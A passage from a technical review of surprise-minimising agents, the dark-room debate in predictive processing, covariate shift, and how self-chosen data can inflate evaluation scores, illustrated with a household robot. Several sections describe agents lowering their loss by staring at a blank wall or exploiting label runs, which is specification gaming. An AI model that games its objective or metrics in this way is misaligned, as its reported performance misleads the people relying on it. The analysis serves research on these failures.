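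The sum can be misleading, however. In Gravitar, the *SMiRL* agent lowered entropy by more than it did in Tetris, but the sum is positive because the novelty seeker raised entropy by an even larger amount. In River Raid, the agent trained to reduce entropy failed to do so and ended up with more of it than the random agent.

One of the test worlds, HauntedHouse, has a safe room that is much like the household robot's blank wall. Enemies chase the agent through a building until it reaches this room, which they can't enter. The doors are in different places each time, so the agent has to put up with surprises on the way. The designers want the agent to hide in the safe room, but a household robot that hides has stopped collecting useful data.

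The agent needed an extra reward for visiting rarely seen states to find the safe room. With that reward, it learned to search for the doors. A novelty reward also improved its gait on the treadmill but did not help on the cliff or the pedestal. An agent that minimises surprise may therefore need to explore first to find the calmest place it can reach.

A Tetris player also can't look away from the board, whereas a household robot can make its observations predictable by turning its camera to the wall, even while the kitchen stays busy. Berseth and colleagues point out that the choice of observations strongly affects what a surprise-minimising agent does. If the household robot's state included a fixed ceiling camera in every room, turning its head would no longer make the reward easy to get, but shutting the family out of the kitchen might.

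### An objective that looks away and a reward that looks closer

Chen, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, apply the same idea to a camera that follows people. A perception model predicts an encoding of the next frame, arranged as a grid of cells, and learns from its squared error. A second network chooses how the robot moves. The stated objective is to choose the action a that minimises

‖o(a) − ô‖² + λ Σ αᵢⱼ(a) · ‖oᵢⱼ(a) − ôᵢⱼ‖².

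Here o(a) is the observation that follows the action and ô is the predicted one. The second term is a weighted sum of the grid cells' errors, with larger weights α for cells with larger errors. λ is fixed at 1.

Taken literally, this objective would make the robot turn to a wall. Suppose each view has two cells, and the loss adds the sum of their errors to a weighted average of them. With a walking person in view, the errors are 0.8 and 0.1, and nearly all the weight falls on the larger one, so the total is about 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. At the wall, both errors are 0.02, so the total is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

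But Chen and colleagues train the robot's movements with a different formula:

r = −‖c − u‖,

where c is the centre of the frame and u is the position of the cell with the highest error. The robot earns the maximum reward, zero, when the thing it predicts worst is in the middle of the picture. It therefore follows the walking person. At a blank wall, the cell with the highest error would jump about with the camera noise. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a grid of 7 × 7 cells, its average distance from the centre is 2.65 cells, so the average reward is −2.65.

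Chen and colleagues connect the two formulas by arguing that looking at badly predicted regions improves the model, which lowers the error over time. That argument relies on the learning effect. When the model is fixed, the stated objective rewards only the selection effect, because it favours whichever action leads to an easier observation. An engineer who implemented the published objective instead of the published reward could get a robot that avoids people.

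The argument also holds only if training can reduce the error. The reward depends on where the error is highest, not on how large it is, so the agent can get as much reward for a blinking light on a router as for a person if nothing else in view is harder to predict.

The trained robot's behaviour fits the reward. It backs away when a person comes too close, and when it loses someone it searches in the direction where it last saw them. When a second person appears, it stays with the first until that person's movements become predictable. If the person hardly moves, it sometimes turns to the stairs or the furniture.

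Chen and colleagues trained the system in a simulated room with varied lighting and textures and tested it there and in two simulated cities. Each table cell gives the simulator's tracking reward, followed by the average episode length in steps. "Hybrid" adds the simulator's reward to *EASE*'s own signal, and "supervised" uses the simulator's reward alone. AD-VAT+ is an earlier tracker that learned by competing with a target trained to escape, and PredLearn-PID combines a predictive model with a conventional feedback controller.

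| Method | City | Urban City | Random Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EASE* | 273 / 500 | 155 / 443 | 214 / 491 |
| *EASE*, hybrid | 233 / 500 | 253 / 496 | 438 / 500 |
| *EASE*, supervised | 248 / 500 | 290 / 490 | 459 / 500 |
| AD-VAT+ | 326 / 483 | 322 / 488 | 427 / 493 |
| PredLearn-PID | 114 / 343 | 71 / 349 | 115 / 319 |

Chen and colleagues write that *EASE* matches or exceeds existing reinforcement learning methods. The episode lengths partly support this, but its tracking reward is lower than that of AD-VAT+ in all three places, and less than half as high in Urban City. *EASE* clearly beats PredLearn-PID, the other method here that learns from prediction. Following the largest prediction error is a fair substitute for following a person, since people are often the least predictable thing in a room.

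In a test with a real wheeled robot and only three actors in an office-like space, human judges decided that *EASE* was tracking its target in 94.4% of frames, compared with 98.0% for the supervised version and 91.0% for the hybrid.

*EASE* does select easy observations in one part of the system, which summarises what it has seen. It divides the video into events and keeps the frame with the lowest prediction error from each. This is fairly harmless because each event contributes only one frame, so a long stretch of hallway can't fill the summary. Judges gave the summaries 4.58 out of 5 for covering the significant events.

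### The dark room

Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated the parked robot's problem as it applies to brains. According to *predictive processing*, a family of theories in cognitive science, the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. The most ambitious version, neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, extends the idea to living things in general. The *surprise* of an observation is its log loss under the agent's model. *Free energy* is an upper bound on surprise that the agent can calculate.

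An agent can lower its surprise by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, or by acting to get observations it expects. *Active inference* is the theory that organisms do both.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, present the standard objection in a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. If animals minimise surprise, they should find a dark, unchanging chamber and stay there, but they don't. *The Problems with Prediction* identifies several complaints in this example. The theory seems to imply that animals avoid stimulation and to leave no room for play and exploration, and the usual repairs may make it untestable.

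Friston replies, as do Schwartenbeck and colleagues, that a dark room is surprising to creatures that don't expect to be in one. On this view, an agent minimises its long-term surprise given a model m, H[S | m], rather than the plain entropy of its states, H[S]. The model includes prior beliefs, some of them innate, such as an aversion to dehydration. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat, unlike a human, might well expect to spend a long time in the dark.

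The reply adds built-in expectations to error minimisation, and a robot's designer would have to provide them. *Active inference* (2019) calls such expectations a target distribution and notes that an agent can also learn its own preferences over outcomes. Learning preferences would be risky for the household robot, because after a month at the wall it might learn to prefer seeing a white wall.

### Expectations that resist the evidence

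Sun and Firestone renewed the challenge in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, since it gets worse until the person dies. The theory therefore has to explain why minimising prediction error would make anyone leave, even to eat.

They also question why an agent would act on an expectation instead of giving it up. Someone who predicts that they will drink water but isn't drinking can remove the error by fetching a glass or by revising the prediction, and revising it is often easier. People give up even predictions that a defender might say resist revision, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", if the water is unsafe or they are fasting. Adding an exception for every such case turns the prediction into a description of whatever people do.

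Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute over behaviourism. B. F. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation fits any behaviour. Similarly, "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will" is either false or trivially true.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents hold some favourable predictions with high *precision*, which is the confidence the agent places in a prediction or an observation. In the simplest mathematical case, precision is one divided by the variance, and the updated belief is an average weighted by precision. Suppose the household robot predicts that its battery is at 80%, with a variance of 4, and receives a reading of 20% that it treats as having a variance of 100. Its new estimate is

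(80/4 + 20/100) / (1/4 + 1/100) ≈ 78%.

The prediction has hardly moved, so most of the error remains until the robot drives to its charger. With the variances swapped, the estimate would be 22%, and the robot would accept that its battery is low. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that precision can be innate or come from habit and social learning. They think a hunger striker, for example, gives social or ideological expectations more precision than signals from the body.

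The battery example also shows the method's danger. A robot that acts on a precise but false belief must keep that belief out of its other decisions, such as whether it has enough charge for another trip. Van de Cruys and colleagues acknowledge that expectations must be optimistic but realistic enough to avoid rapid disappointment.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond with the "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Most people would leave it, even though expectations about blood sugar or temperature give them no reason to. The household robot already has such a room in its charging dock, which keeps the battery full while the camera faces the wall. To get the robot off the dock, the designer would need to add expectations about what it sees.

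Sun and Firestone also argue that if optimism covers friends and hikes, the explanation reintroduces desires, because what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. They add that people often try to prevent what they predict. For example, someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash, but a mechanism that makes predictions come true should push them to drink.

The objection that this approach smuggles in desires matters less for a robot, because nobody expects its designer to derive every goal from a single principle. Berseth and colleagues, for example, started the *SMiRL* model with pictures of the Tetris boards they wanted, and the agent built similar ones. Starting it with eight recordings of walking helped the humanoid learn to walk faster and fall less. The wanted behaviour came largely from the examples. To make the household robot look at the whole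 flat this way, a designer would have to specify in advance how much of each view it should expect.

### A value on information

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different answer to Sun and Firestone's first paper. An agent that minimises error over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so leaving the dark room makes sense even if it means more error at first.

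Formally, the agent minimises *expected free energy*, a score for a planned sequence of actions. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) treats it as a separate objective from ordinary free energy, which improves the agent's beliefs about what it is observing now. There are several versions of expected free energy. A common one is

G = E[−ln p(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o), q(s))].

The first term is the expected surprise of the outcomes o under the agent's preferences p. The second is the expected *information gain*, which measures how far the outcomes would shift the agent's beliefs q about the world's hidden state s. Information gain is subtracted, so minimising G favours gaining information.

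Suppose the household robot can look at the wall, which it knows perfectly, or into the kitchen, where it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is cooking. One look into the kitchen would settle the question and gain the robot ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. Its preferences assign 40% to the wall and 30% to each of the two possible kitchen views, so it slightly prefers the wall to either view. The table compares the two options under different objectives, and the robot picks the option with the lower value.

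| Objective | Wall | Kitchen | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise under the robot's own forecast | 0 | 0.69 | Wall |
| Preferences only | 0.92 | 1.20 | Wall |
| Preferences that assign 10% to the wall and 45% to each kitchen view | 2.30 | 0.80 | Kitchen |
| Expected free energy with the original preferences | 0.92 | 0.51 | Kitchen |
| The same, after one look into the kitchen | 0.92 | 1.20 | Wall |

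Built-in expectations can send the robot to the kitchen every time, even when it learns nothing there, whereas the information term sends it only while it has something to find out. With the information term, the robot goes back to the wall after one look and stays there until it becomes uncertain about the kitchen again. An agent that prefers dull views could therefore explore a static flat thoroughly and then stop moving.

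The information term can also distinguish the kitchen from the tree outside the window. If a robot's model already represents the leaves' motion as random, the expected information gain from watching them is zero, even though the prediction error is high. *EASE*'s reward does not make this distinction, and it could keep the household robot at the window for a long time.

Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises from the mathematics once inference extends into the future, without being added by hand. The term encourages exploration, which a plain sum of future errors does not always do. Suppose a robot that minimises the plain sum has an hourly loss of 0.02 at the wall and 0.60 in the kitchen. Practising in the kitchen for an hour adds 0.58 to its total loss. If the practice lowers the loss on later kitchen visits by 0.10 an hour, it reduces the total only if the robot has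 to spend at least six more hours there. If the robot never has to go back, the practice reduces no later loss, however far ahead the robot plans. A long horizon therefore favours exploration only when the agent can't avoid the things it would learn about, as in the unstable worlds of *SMiRL*.

In their second paper, Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify the length of the horizon, which could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. With that much freedom, the theory could fit almost any behaviour. Sun and Firestone also point to cases where better prediction seems irrelevant, such as replaying a favourite song or taking a last trip while terminally ill.

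Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, not as a hypothesis. They point to specific predictions about eye movements. Klein, in another reply, urges supporters of predictive processing to consider the brain's limits on space, speed and energy, since a theory can match behaviour without describing how the brain produces it.

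A robot's designer can avoid some of this dispute by writing down the horizon and the preferences before the robot starts. Anyone can then check whether the robot leaves the wall as predicted. But they still have to calculate the information gain, which is easy for one yes-or-no question and much harder for a camera with millions of pixels.

### A model that need not be accurate

The previous replies change what the agent expects or give it a reason to learn. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) instead question the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. They studied the problem with a simulated agent that uses active inference, and they propose that the paradox arises mainly from this assumption.

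In active inference, a model can work as a set of targets. *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2017), a paper on movement towards or away from light, describes action as changing the world until the sensory input meets the model's expectations. The Khepera's model can be read in the same way. Its prediction that nothing would change worked well as an instruction to hold the ball steady, even though a moving robot's sensor readings usually do change.

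This helps to explain how an animal can act well without an accurate picture of its surroundings. It is less useful to an engineer whose robot collects data to train its perception model, because the data is meant to make that model accurate. If the household robot's model always predicted a clear kitchen floor, the robot could lower its error by tidying up or by looking only at a corner where nobody drops anything. Neither would make the model better at recognising what is on the floor.

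## What a narrow stream of data does to the model

While the household robot faces the wall, its perception model keeps training, almost entirely on frames of the wall. The family then relies on the same model in the kitchen. This mismatch is called *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs differs between training and use, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Shimodaira (2000) introduced the idea to statistics in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Covariate shift is common wherever a learner influences what data it gets. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists active learning, in which the learner picks the examples that people label, and off-policy reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from another policy's experience.

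*Coverage* is the extent to which the gathered data include the situations in which the model will be used. It depends on both the data and the use. For example, a month of hallway frames provides good coverage for patrolling a hallway but almost none for working in a kitchen.

Training mostly on one place can make a very small model worse at predicting the others. Suppose the wall has a brightness of 0.9, the other three places have a brightness of 0.5, and the model can give only one guess for the whole flat. With equal visits, the best guess is 0.6, and the squared error in the kitchen is 0.01. With the wall-seeker's schedule (94% wall, 2% for each other place), the best guess is 0.876. The error at the wall almost disappears, but the error in the kitchen rises to 0.141, about fourteen times as much. A larger model could avoid this trade-off by learning a separate brightness for each place,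 provided it has enough frames of each.

### Making the rare frames count for more

The standard repair is to give each frame a weight. If u(x) is the share of observation x in use and d(x) its share in training, the *density ratio* is

w(x) = u(x) / d(x).

Weighting each training loss by this ratio gives the average loss in use, because d(x) · w(x) = u(x). Suppose the wall-seeker has collected 10,000 frames and the family will use the robot equally in all four places.

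| Place | Frames | Share in training | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 9,400 | 94% | 25% | 0.27 |
| Corridor | 200 | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Kitchen | 200 | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Window | 200 | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |

With the losses from the earlier example, the plain average over these frames is 0.0548. The weighted average is 0.455, the same as it would be with equal visits. If the one-guess model trains on the weighted loss, its best guess returns to 0.6.

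The weights can't add information, however. *P3O* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines the *effective sample size* as the number of frames from the right mix that would give an equally good estimate. The usual formula is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

summed over all frames. Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 94,400, so the effective sample is about 1,060 frames. The robot would have done as well by visiting all four places equally and going home after a tenth of the time.

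Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats frames as independent. At ten frames a second, 200 kitchen frames are 20 seconds of video, perhaps from a single visit.

If the robot had collected only two kitchen frames and spent the rest of that time at the wall, each frame would have a weight of 1,250 and the effective sample size would be about 31. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a fitted model can then depend on a few examples, or on just one. If someone was standing in front of the stove in both frames, the model would treat that as how a kitchen looks.

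One compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira. A power of 0.5 turns the weights into 0.52 and 3.54 and increases the effective sample size to about 4,860 frames. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it toward the wall, which now accounts for 70% of the total weight when it should account for 25%.

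Dividing a flat into four places also makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose 90% of the frames come from daytime and the family uses the robot equally by day and by night. If lighting is independent of place, the effective sample falls again, from 1,060 to about 380. Each further difference between the two mixes reduces it more. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) studies the link between dimensionality and effective sample size, and recommends reducing the number of features before computing weights. With camera images, somebody would first have to decide which features matter.

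Weighting can't help with a place the robot has never visited. The method requires that every input that can occur in use can also occur in training. If the robot has no frames of the bathroom, d is zero there, so the ratio is undefined and there are no frames to weight.

Hansen and Wang (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on video from 200 simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot arm or playing an arcade game. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. They then continued training while drawing equally from every task. This rebalancing helped a little where data were scarce but did not reduce squared error on tasks with no training data. Reconstruction quality rose from 38.29 to 38.93 decibels on ten of the training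 tasks (ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error) and went from 17.34 to 17.12 on ten tasks the model had never trained on. A second measure, of how similar the pictures look to a person, improved slightly on the new tasks but stayed more than 40 times worse than on the old ones.

When the model fails on new tasks, its output still looks plausible. Hansen and Wang describe a maze with an unfamiliar layout, where the model may redraw the player and the goal in the right positions but copy the walls from a maze in its training data. They call such fluent but wrong output *hallucination*, and found that it concentrates where training data are sparse.

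### How a place becomes familiar

So far the visiting schedule has been fixed. If the robot instead prefers views with a low loss and its model learns from each visit, the schedule and the model affect each other.

Take two places that are equally easy to learn. Each starts with a loss of 0.5, and every visit cuts the loss at the visited place by 10%. The robot always goes where the loss is lower. At first there is nothing to choose between them, so it tosses a coin and goes, say, to the study. The loss there falls to 0.45, which is now the lower of the two, so the robot goes back. After 20 visits the losses are

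0.5 · 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.06 in the study and 0.5 in the bedroom.

Nothing about the rooms explains the difference. Had the coin landed the other way, the bedroom would be the easy place.

If the robot had alternated between the two rooms, both losses would be 0.17. Its loss on the latest frames would be almost three times the stubborn robot's 0.06, but it would see better across the two rooms, with an average loss of 0.17 rather than 0.28.

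The loop can also settle on the worse room. Suppose the study has an irreducible error of 0.3, because a fan keeps moving the papers, while the bedroom could reach zero. Each visit to the study removes 10% of the loss above 0.3, so after 20 visits the loss there is about 0.32. The bedroom's loss is still 0.5, so the robot stays in the study and never collects the frames it would need to learn that the bedroom is easier.

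Generalisation weakens the loop. If each visit to the study also cut the bedroom's loss by 5%, because both rooms have doors, floors and lamps, the bedroom's loss would be 0.18 after 20 visits. The robot would still never go there, but its model would perform better if someone carried it in. The harm from a narrow stream of data therefore depends on how closely the unseen places resemble the seen ones, which is hard to know in advance for a place with no data.

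### Bad bootstraps

A robot can get stuck in this way even if it isn't seeking low loss. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) uses the term *bad bootstrap* for a cycle in which an agent chooses its actions using a faulty early model, and those actions produce data that never correct the model.

They simulated a bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. At each step it senses only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can *run*, moving one unit forward, or *tumble*, turning to a random new direction. It should run when the concentration rises ahead and tumble when it falls, but each simulated agent began with random beliefs about where the two actions lead and updated them from experience.

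Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions while learning. Goal-directed agents took whichever action they thought more likely to leave them facing a rising concentration, which is the "preferences only" objective from the kitchen example. Information-seeking agents took the action from which they expected to learn most about their model. A third group combined the two aims, and a fourth acted at random. The researchers then switched off learning and tested all the agents using the combined rule, so that only the learned models differed.

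After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of the goal-directed agents failed to get more than 50 units closer to the source in a 1,000-step test. No agents in the other three groups failed. Extending the learning phase to 10,000 steps did not change these results, so slow learning does not explain the failures.

The researchers examined one failed model in detail. When the concentration was already rising ahead, the model predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it that way. Suppose an agent with such a model gives tumbling a 50% chance of success and running 40%, when running would in fact nearly always work. The agent tumbles and ends up facing the right way about half the time, which confirms its estimate for tumbling. Because it never runs, it makes no observations that could correct its estimate for running.

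An agent with a failed model, given the combined objective and allowed to keep learning, tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had little left to learn about tumbling, so the value of learning about running led it to run. A few runs corrected its belief about running, and from then on it ran whenever the concentration rose ahead.

After 300 steps of learning, Tschantz and colleagues also measured how well each agent predicted the results of its own chosen actions and of random ones. The goal-directed agents had the lowest error on their own actions, although their models were the least accurate overall. The information seekers had the highest error on their own actions, but their models were among the most accurate. Ranking the four groups by loss on self-collected data would therefore have put the worst models first and one of the two best groups last.

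Narrow data also had an advantage in the simulation. Agents with the combined objective learned less accurate models than the information seekers but reached the source after less learning, because they spent their time on the transitions that matter for getting there. A cleaning robot may similarly benefit from learning about the floor at the expense of the ceiling. The wall-seeker does not benefit, because what it learns about the wall isn't useful.

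This world is tiny, with two actions and two things to sense. Agents learned as much in it by acting at random as by seeking information, but this was no longer true once the researchers enlarged it. The 36% is therefore weak evidence of how often a real robot would get stuck.

### What the buffer loses

Storing old frames in a replay buffer is a partial defence. Tschantz and colleagues point out that replay buffers were introduced largely to make learning depend less on current behaviour. A buffer helps as long as it still holds frames that differ from the ones now being collected.

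If each new frame replaces the oldest one, a night parked at the wall leaves the household robot's buffer with nothing but frames of the wall. If each new frame replaces a random one, the other frames disappear more slowly. Suppose 50,000 of the 200,000 stored frames show the kitchen when the robot parks. About 18,000 of them remain after five and a half hours, and about 670 after a full day.

The model can then lose what it had learned. The one-guess model had predicted a brightness of 0.6 for the flat. After training on a buffer of only wall data, it predicts 0.9, and its error in the kitchen rises from 0.01 to 0.16. A large network has room to keep separate knowledge of the kitchen, but no training batch now penalises updates that damage that knowledge.

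A result from Hansen and Wang may show this. They trained their rebalanced world model further on 20 tasks, ten of them new, with 50 recordings per task from different sources. In one set the agent did nothing, so it is a fair stand-in for a parked robot. They then used each model to plan actions in the new tasks. The table gives some of the planning scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Further training data | Reconstruction (decibels) | Planning score |
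|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 34.74 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | 35.86 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.11 | 0.362 |

Further training on idle recordings cut the squared error of the model's images by a factor of more than 50 and closed most of the gap to training on human play. But it also made the model worse for planning than it had been with no further training. Recordings of a robot standing still can teach the model what a room looks like, but not what happens when the robot pushes something.

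Forgetting is only one possible reason for the drop. The planner also relies on a component that predicts reward, and idle recordings contain few successes for it to learn from. The experiments all took place in simulation, and each score averages only three attempts per task. The reconstruction test used expert and human recordings, which favours models trained on such recordings.

### Two checkpoints, two sets of recordings

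In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) provide the closest test of how a policy's breadth affects a world model. They trained robot arm policies to imitate demonstrations and found that with long training, a policy becomes more reliable from some starting positions but stops succeeding from others altogether. They measure coverage as the chance that at least one of many attempts from the same start succeeds, which is narrower than the sense used here.

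An example with two starting positions shows why that measure differs from the average success rate. A policy that succeeds half the time from both averages 50%, and so does one that succeeds 90% of the time from the first and 10% from the second. With ten attempts from each start, the chance of at least one success, averaged over the two starts, is 99.9% for the even policy and 83% for the uneven one.

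For each of two simulated tasks, threading and tidying away a mug, the researchers built two training sets. Each contained the same 200 demonstrations plus 1,000 recordings, which came from an earlier, higher-coverage checkpoint in one set and the final, lower-coverage checkpoint in the other. They kept the failed attempts because a world model can learn from them too. They then trained the same type of world model on each set and had it predict the next three encoded frames in held-out episodes. A fixed image encoder produced the encodings, so neither model could lower its error by simplifying them.

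The model trained on the higher-coverage recordings had the lower error at all three steps on both tasks. At the second step, its error was 0.1033 on threading, about 2.5% below the lower-coverage model's 0.1059, and 0.1275 on the mug task, about 1.2% below 0.1291. Predicting two steps further ahead raised the error far more than using the lower-coverage data did, with the lower-coverage model's error on the mug task growing from 0.1003 at the first step to 0.1484 at the third.

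The gap was clearer in a version with a real arm pushing a T-shaped block. With 200 recordings from each checkpoint, the higher-coverage data improved the predicted images by 1.1 decibels, or roughly a fifth less squared error.

So a broader policy can supply better training data than a narrower one at the same budget. A robot that seeks low loss might not do the same damage, or might do more. Neither checkpoint was looking for easy observations, and both had learned from people doing something useful. The world model also had no influence on what the policies did next, so no feedback loop could amplify a small difference. The shared demonstrations presumably reduced the contrast too, since even the worse training set contained 200 complete examples of the task. A robot parked at a wall would have no such examples. However, the checkpoints differ in more than coverage. The earlier one also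 varies its actions more between attempts, which alone could make its recordings more informative.

### Low error where nobody is looking

The wall-seeker's average loss of 0.0548 is a problem for the engineer because it would change very little if something went badly wrong. If an update doubled the model's loss in the kitchen from 0.60 to 1.20, the average would rise by 0.15 over equal use, but by only 0.012 on the robot's own frames. The robot could cancel that smaller rise by moving about 1.2% of its time from the window to the wall.

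Coverage of rare events is even worse. If one kitchen frame in a thousand shows a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, and frames are independent, there is an 82% chance that the wall-seeker's 200 kitchen frames include none. Its record would then have no entry, good or bad, for the situation in which a mistake could scald someone. Equal visits would give 2,500 kitchen frames and reduce that chance to 8%.

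More training on the same data may not help, and it can make the model worse on observations that the data barely covers. When Sun, Simchowitz and Song tracked their policies through long training, the training loss kept falling, but part of the loss on held-out demonstrations rose late in training. It rose most for observations with few similar examples in the training set.

Hansen and Wang warn that such errors can also pass unnoticed into a plan. If the household robot's model has trained only on empty floors, it may reconstruct a floor with a toy on it as empty, and the planner will send the robot straight across.

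Scoring the robot on frames it did not choose would expose much of this, though even held-out error can measure the wrong thing. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared imitation policies on a low-cost robot arm, and the policy with the lowest error on held-out actions succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

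## Scoring perception on a held-out stream

The simplest way to score a model on frames it has not trained on is to use every new frame twice. In *test-then-train* scoring, the household robot's model first predicts the new frame, the program records the loss, and only then does the frame go into training. If θₜ is the model after t frames, its score after T tests is

(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θₜ, xₜ₊₁).

Researchers who train classifiers on a stream use the share of correct answers instead of the loss and call it *online accuracy*. Each frame is new when the program scores it, so memorising old frames does not directly improve either score, and nobody has to set data aside for testing.

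With the log loss, measured in bits, the total is also the *online codelength* described in *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024). This is the number of bits needed to encode a stream of labels with a model that learns as it goes. The first label takes log₂ of the number of classes, and each later label takes its log loss. If the robot has to name which of the four places it is in, the first label takes 2 bits. If it then stays at the wall and gives "wall" a probability of 99% each time, the next 999 labels take only 14.5 bits altogether. The codelength is short mostly because the robot stayed where it was, although a short codelength is supposed to mean that the model adapts quickly.

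Test-then-train scoring guarantees that each frame is new, but the robot still chooses which frames it is scored on. The wall-seeker that learns nothing scores about 0.055 on this measure, but it would score 0.455 if it had to visit the four places equally often.

### High scores without looking

The score can be misleading even when the learner doesn't control the stream. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a "blind" classifier that receives no images. It predicts the most common label among the last K correct labels.

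Hammoud and colleagues ran the blind classifier on two large collections of photographs, ordered by time. CGLM contains pictures of 10,788 landmarks, and the task in CLOC is to identify which of 713 regions a picture was taken in. On CGLM, repeating the previous label was correct 50% of the time. On CLOC, the most common of the last ten labels was correct 17% of the time. They put random guessing at 0.01% on CGLM and 2% on CLOC. The blind classifier does well because the same label often appears several times in a row, presumably because people upload several pictures of one place together.

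A neural network can exploit these runs too. Hammoud and colleagues deliberately built one that does, called OverAdapt, which trains only its last layer and only on the most recent images. Its online accuracy was 82% on CGLM and 27% on CLOC. After the whole stream had passed, they tested the final network on separate images covering the same period, and it scored only 5% and 1%, having forgotten nearly everything. A network trained on random samples from all past images scored lower online, at 34% and 14%, but higher on the separate images, at 42% and 18%.

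Their remedy is *near-future accuracy*, which tests the model on an image S places further along the stream instead of the next one. They set S to the smallest value at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. On this metric, OverAdapt's accuracy on CGLM dropped by about 70 percentage points, while the accuracy of the network trained on random samples barely changed.

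At ten frames a second, those shifts would be 26 seconds and 27 minutes of the household robot's video. That is long enough to remove the advantage of a short pause in front of the bookshelf, but not the advantage of spending the night at the wall, because the frame 27 minutes later also shows the wall. The engineer would at least notice this problem when choosing S, because a blind guess of "wall" stays correct at every shift and no value of S would qualify.

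De Lange, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2023), in *EgoAdapt*, found similar runs in video closer to what a household robot sees. They used recordings from 50 people who wore cameras during everyday activities, and the model had to name the current action from 2,740 possibilities. Their *label-window predictor*, another blind baseline, predicts the most common of the last W labels. Its accuracy, averaged so that each action counts equally, was 40.9% with W = 1, 14.8% with W = 4, and 2.9% with the person's whole history.

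For a fairer comparison with trained models, they also let the baseline update only after each batch of four clips. The table gives results for 40 test users. "Online" is accuracy on the next clips, and "hindsight" is the final model's accuracy on everything the user had recorded.

| Method | Online (%) | Hindsight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before adaptation | n/a | 1.2 |
| Label-window predictor | 7.7 | 2.4 |
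| Training, one update per batch | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Training, ten updates per batch | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Ten updates per batch, with replay of old clips | 10.6 | 77.7 |

The blind baseline beats a network that gets one update per batch but loses to one that gets ten. A breakdown for ten other users shows that the extra updates mainly helped the model repeat its earlier predictions. Going from one update to ten raised the gain over the unadapted model from 6.3 to 12.1 points on clips where the person was still doing the same thing as before, but only from 2.8 to 3.0 points on clips where the action had just changed.

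Replay barely changes the online score but greatly changes the hindsight score. The 77.7% hindsight score overstates how well that model would do on new video, because the test reuses clips the model trained on. De Lange and colleagues had little choice but to reuse them, since real streams usually have no clear held-out set.

### Adaptation and generalisation

Carreira, King and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, report two scores. The *in-stream* score measures adaptation to the current surroundings and comes from the video the model is learning from, as in test-then-train scoring. The *out-of-stream* score measures generalisation to other surroundings and comes from a second video, with the optimiser switched off so the model can't learn from the test. If the lights go off for an hour, a model can learn to predict black pixels and get an excellent in-stream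 score, but that will not help it on a second video with the lights on.

The two scores often conflict. Carreira and colleagues stitched existing recordings into long streams, trained on 24 hours of them, and varied how many steps of video the model saw between updates. One task was to predict future frames of head-camera video. Another was to predict the type of object each pixel of an indoor scene would show, scored by intersection over union. The results are for the larger of their two networks.

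| Steps per update | Frame loss, in-stream | Frame loss, out-of-stream | Object score, in-stream | Object score, out-of-stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.457 | 0.251 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.395 | 0.272 |
| 16 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| 64 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.274 |

A lower loss is better, as is a higher object score. Updating at every step gave the best in-stream result and the worst out-of-stream result on both tasks, and the pattern was the same for the smaller network. Tuning the update rate by in-stream loss would therefore have selected the setting that generalised worst. In one example, frequently updated models had such strong priors about the current room that they labelled objects that weren't in the held-out room.

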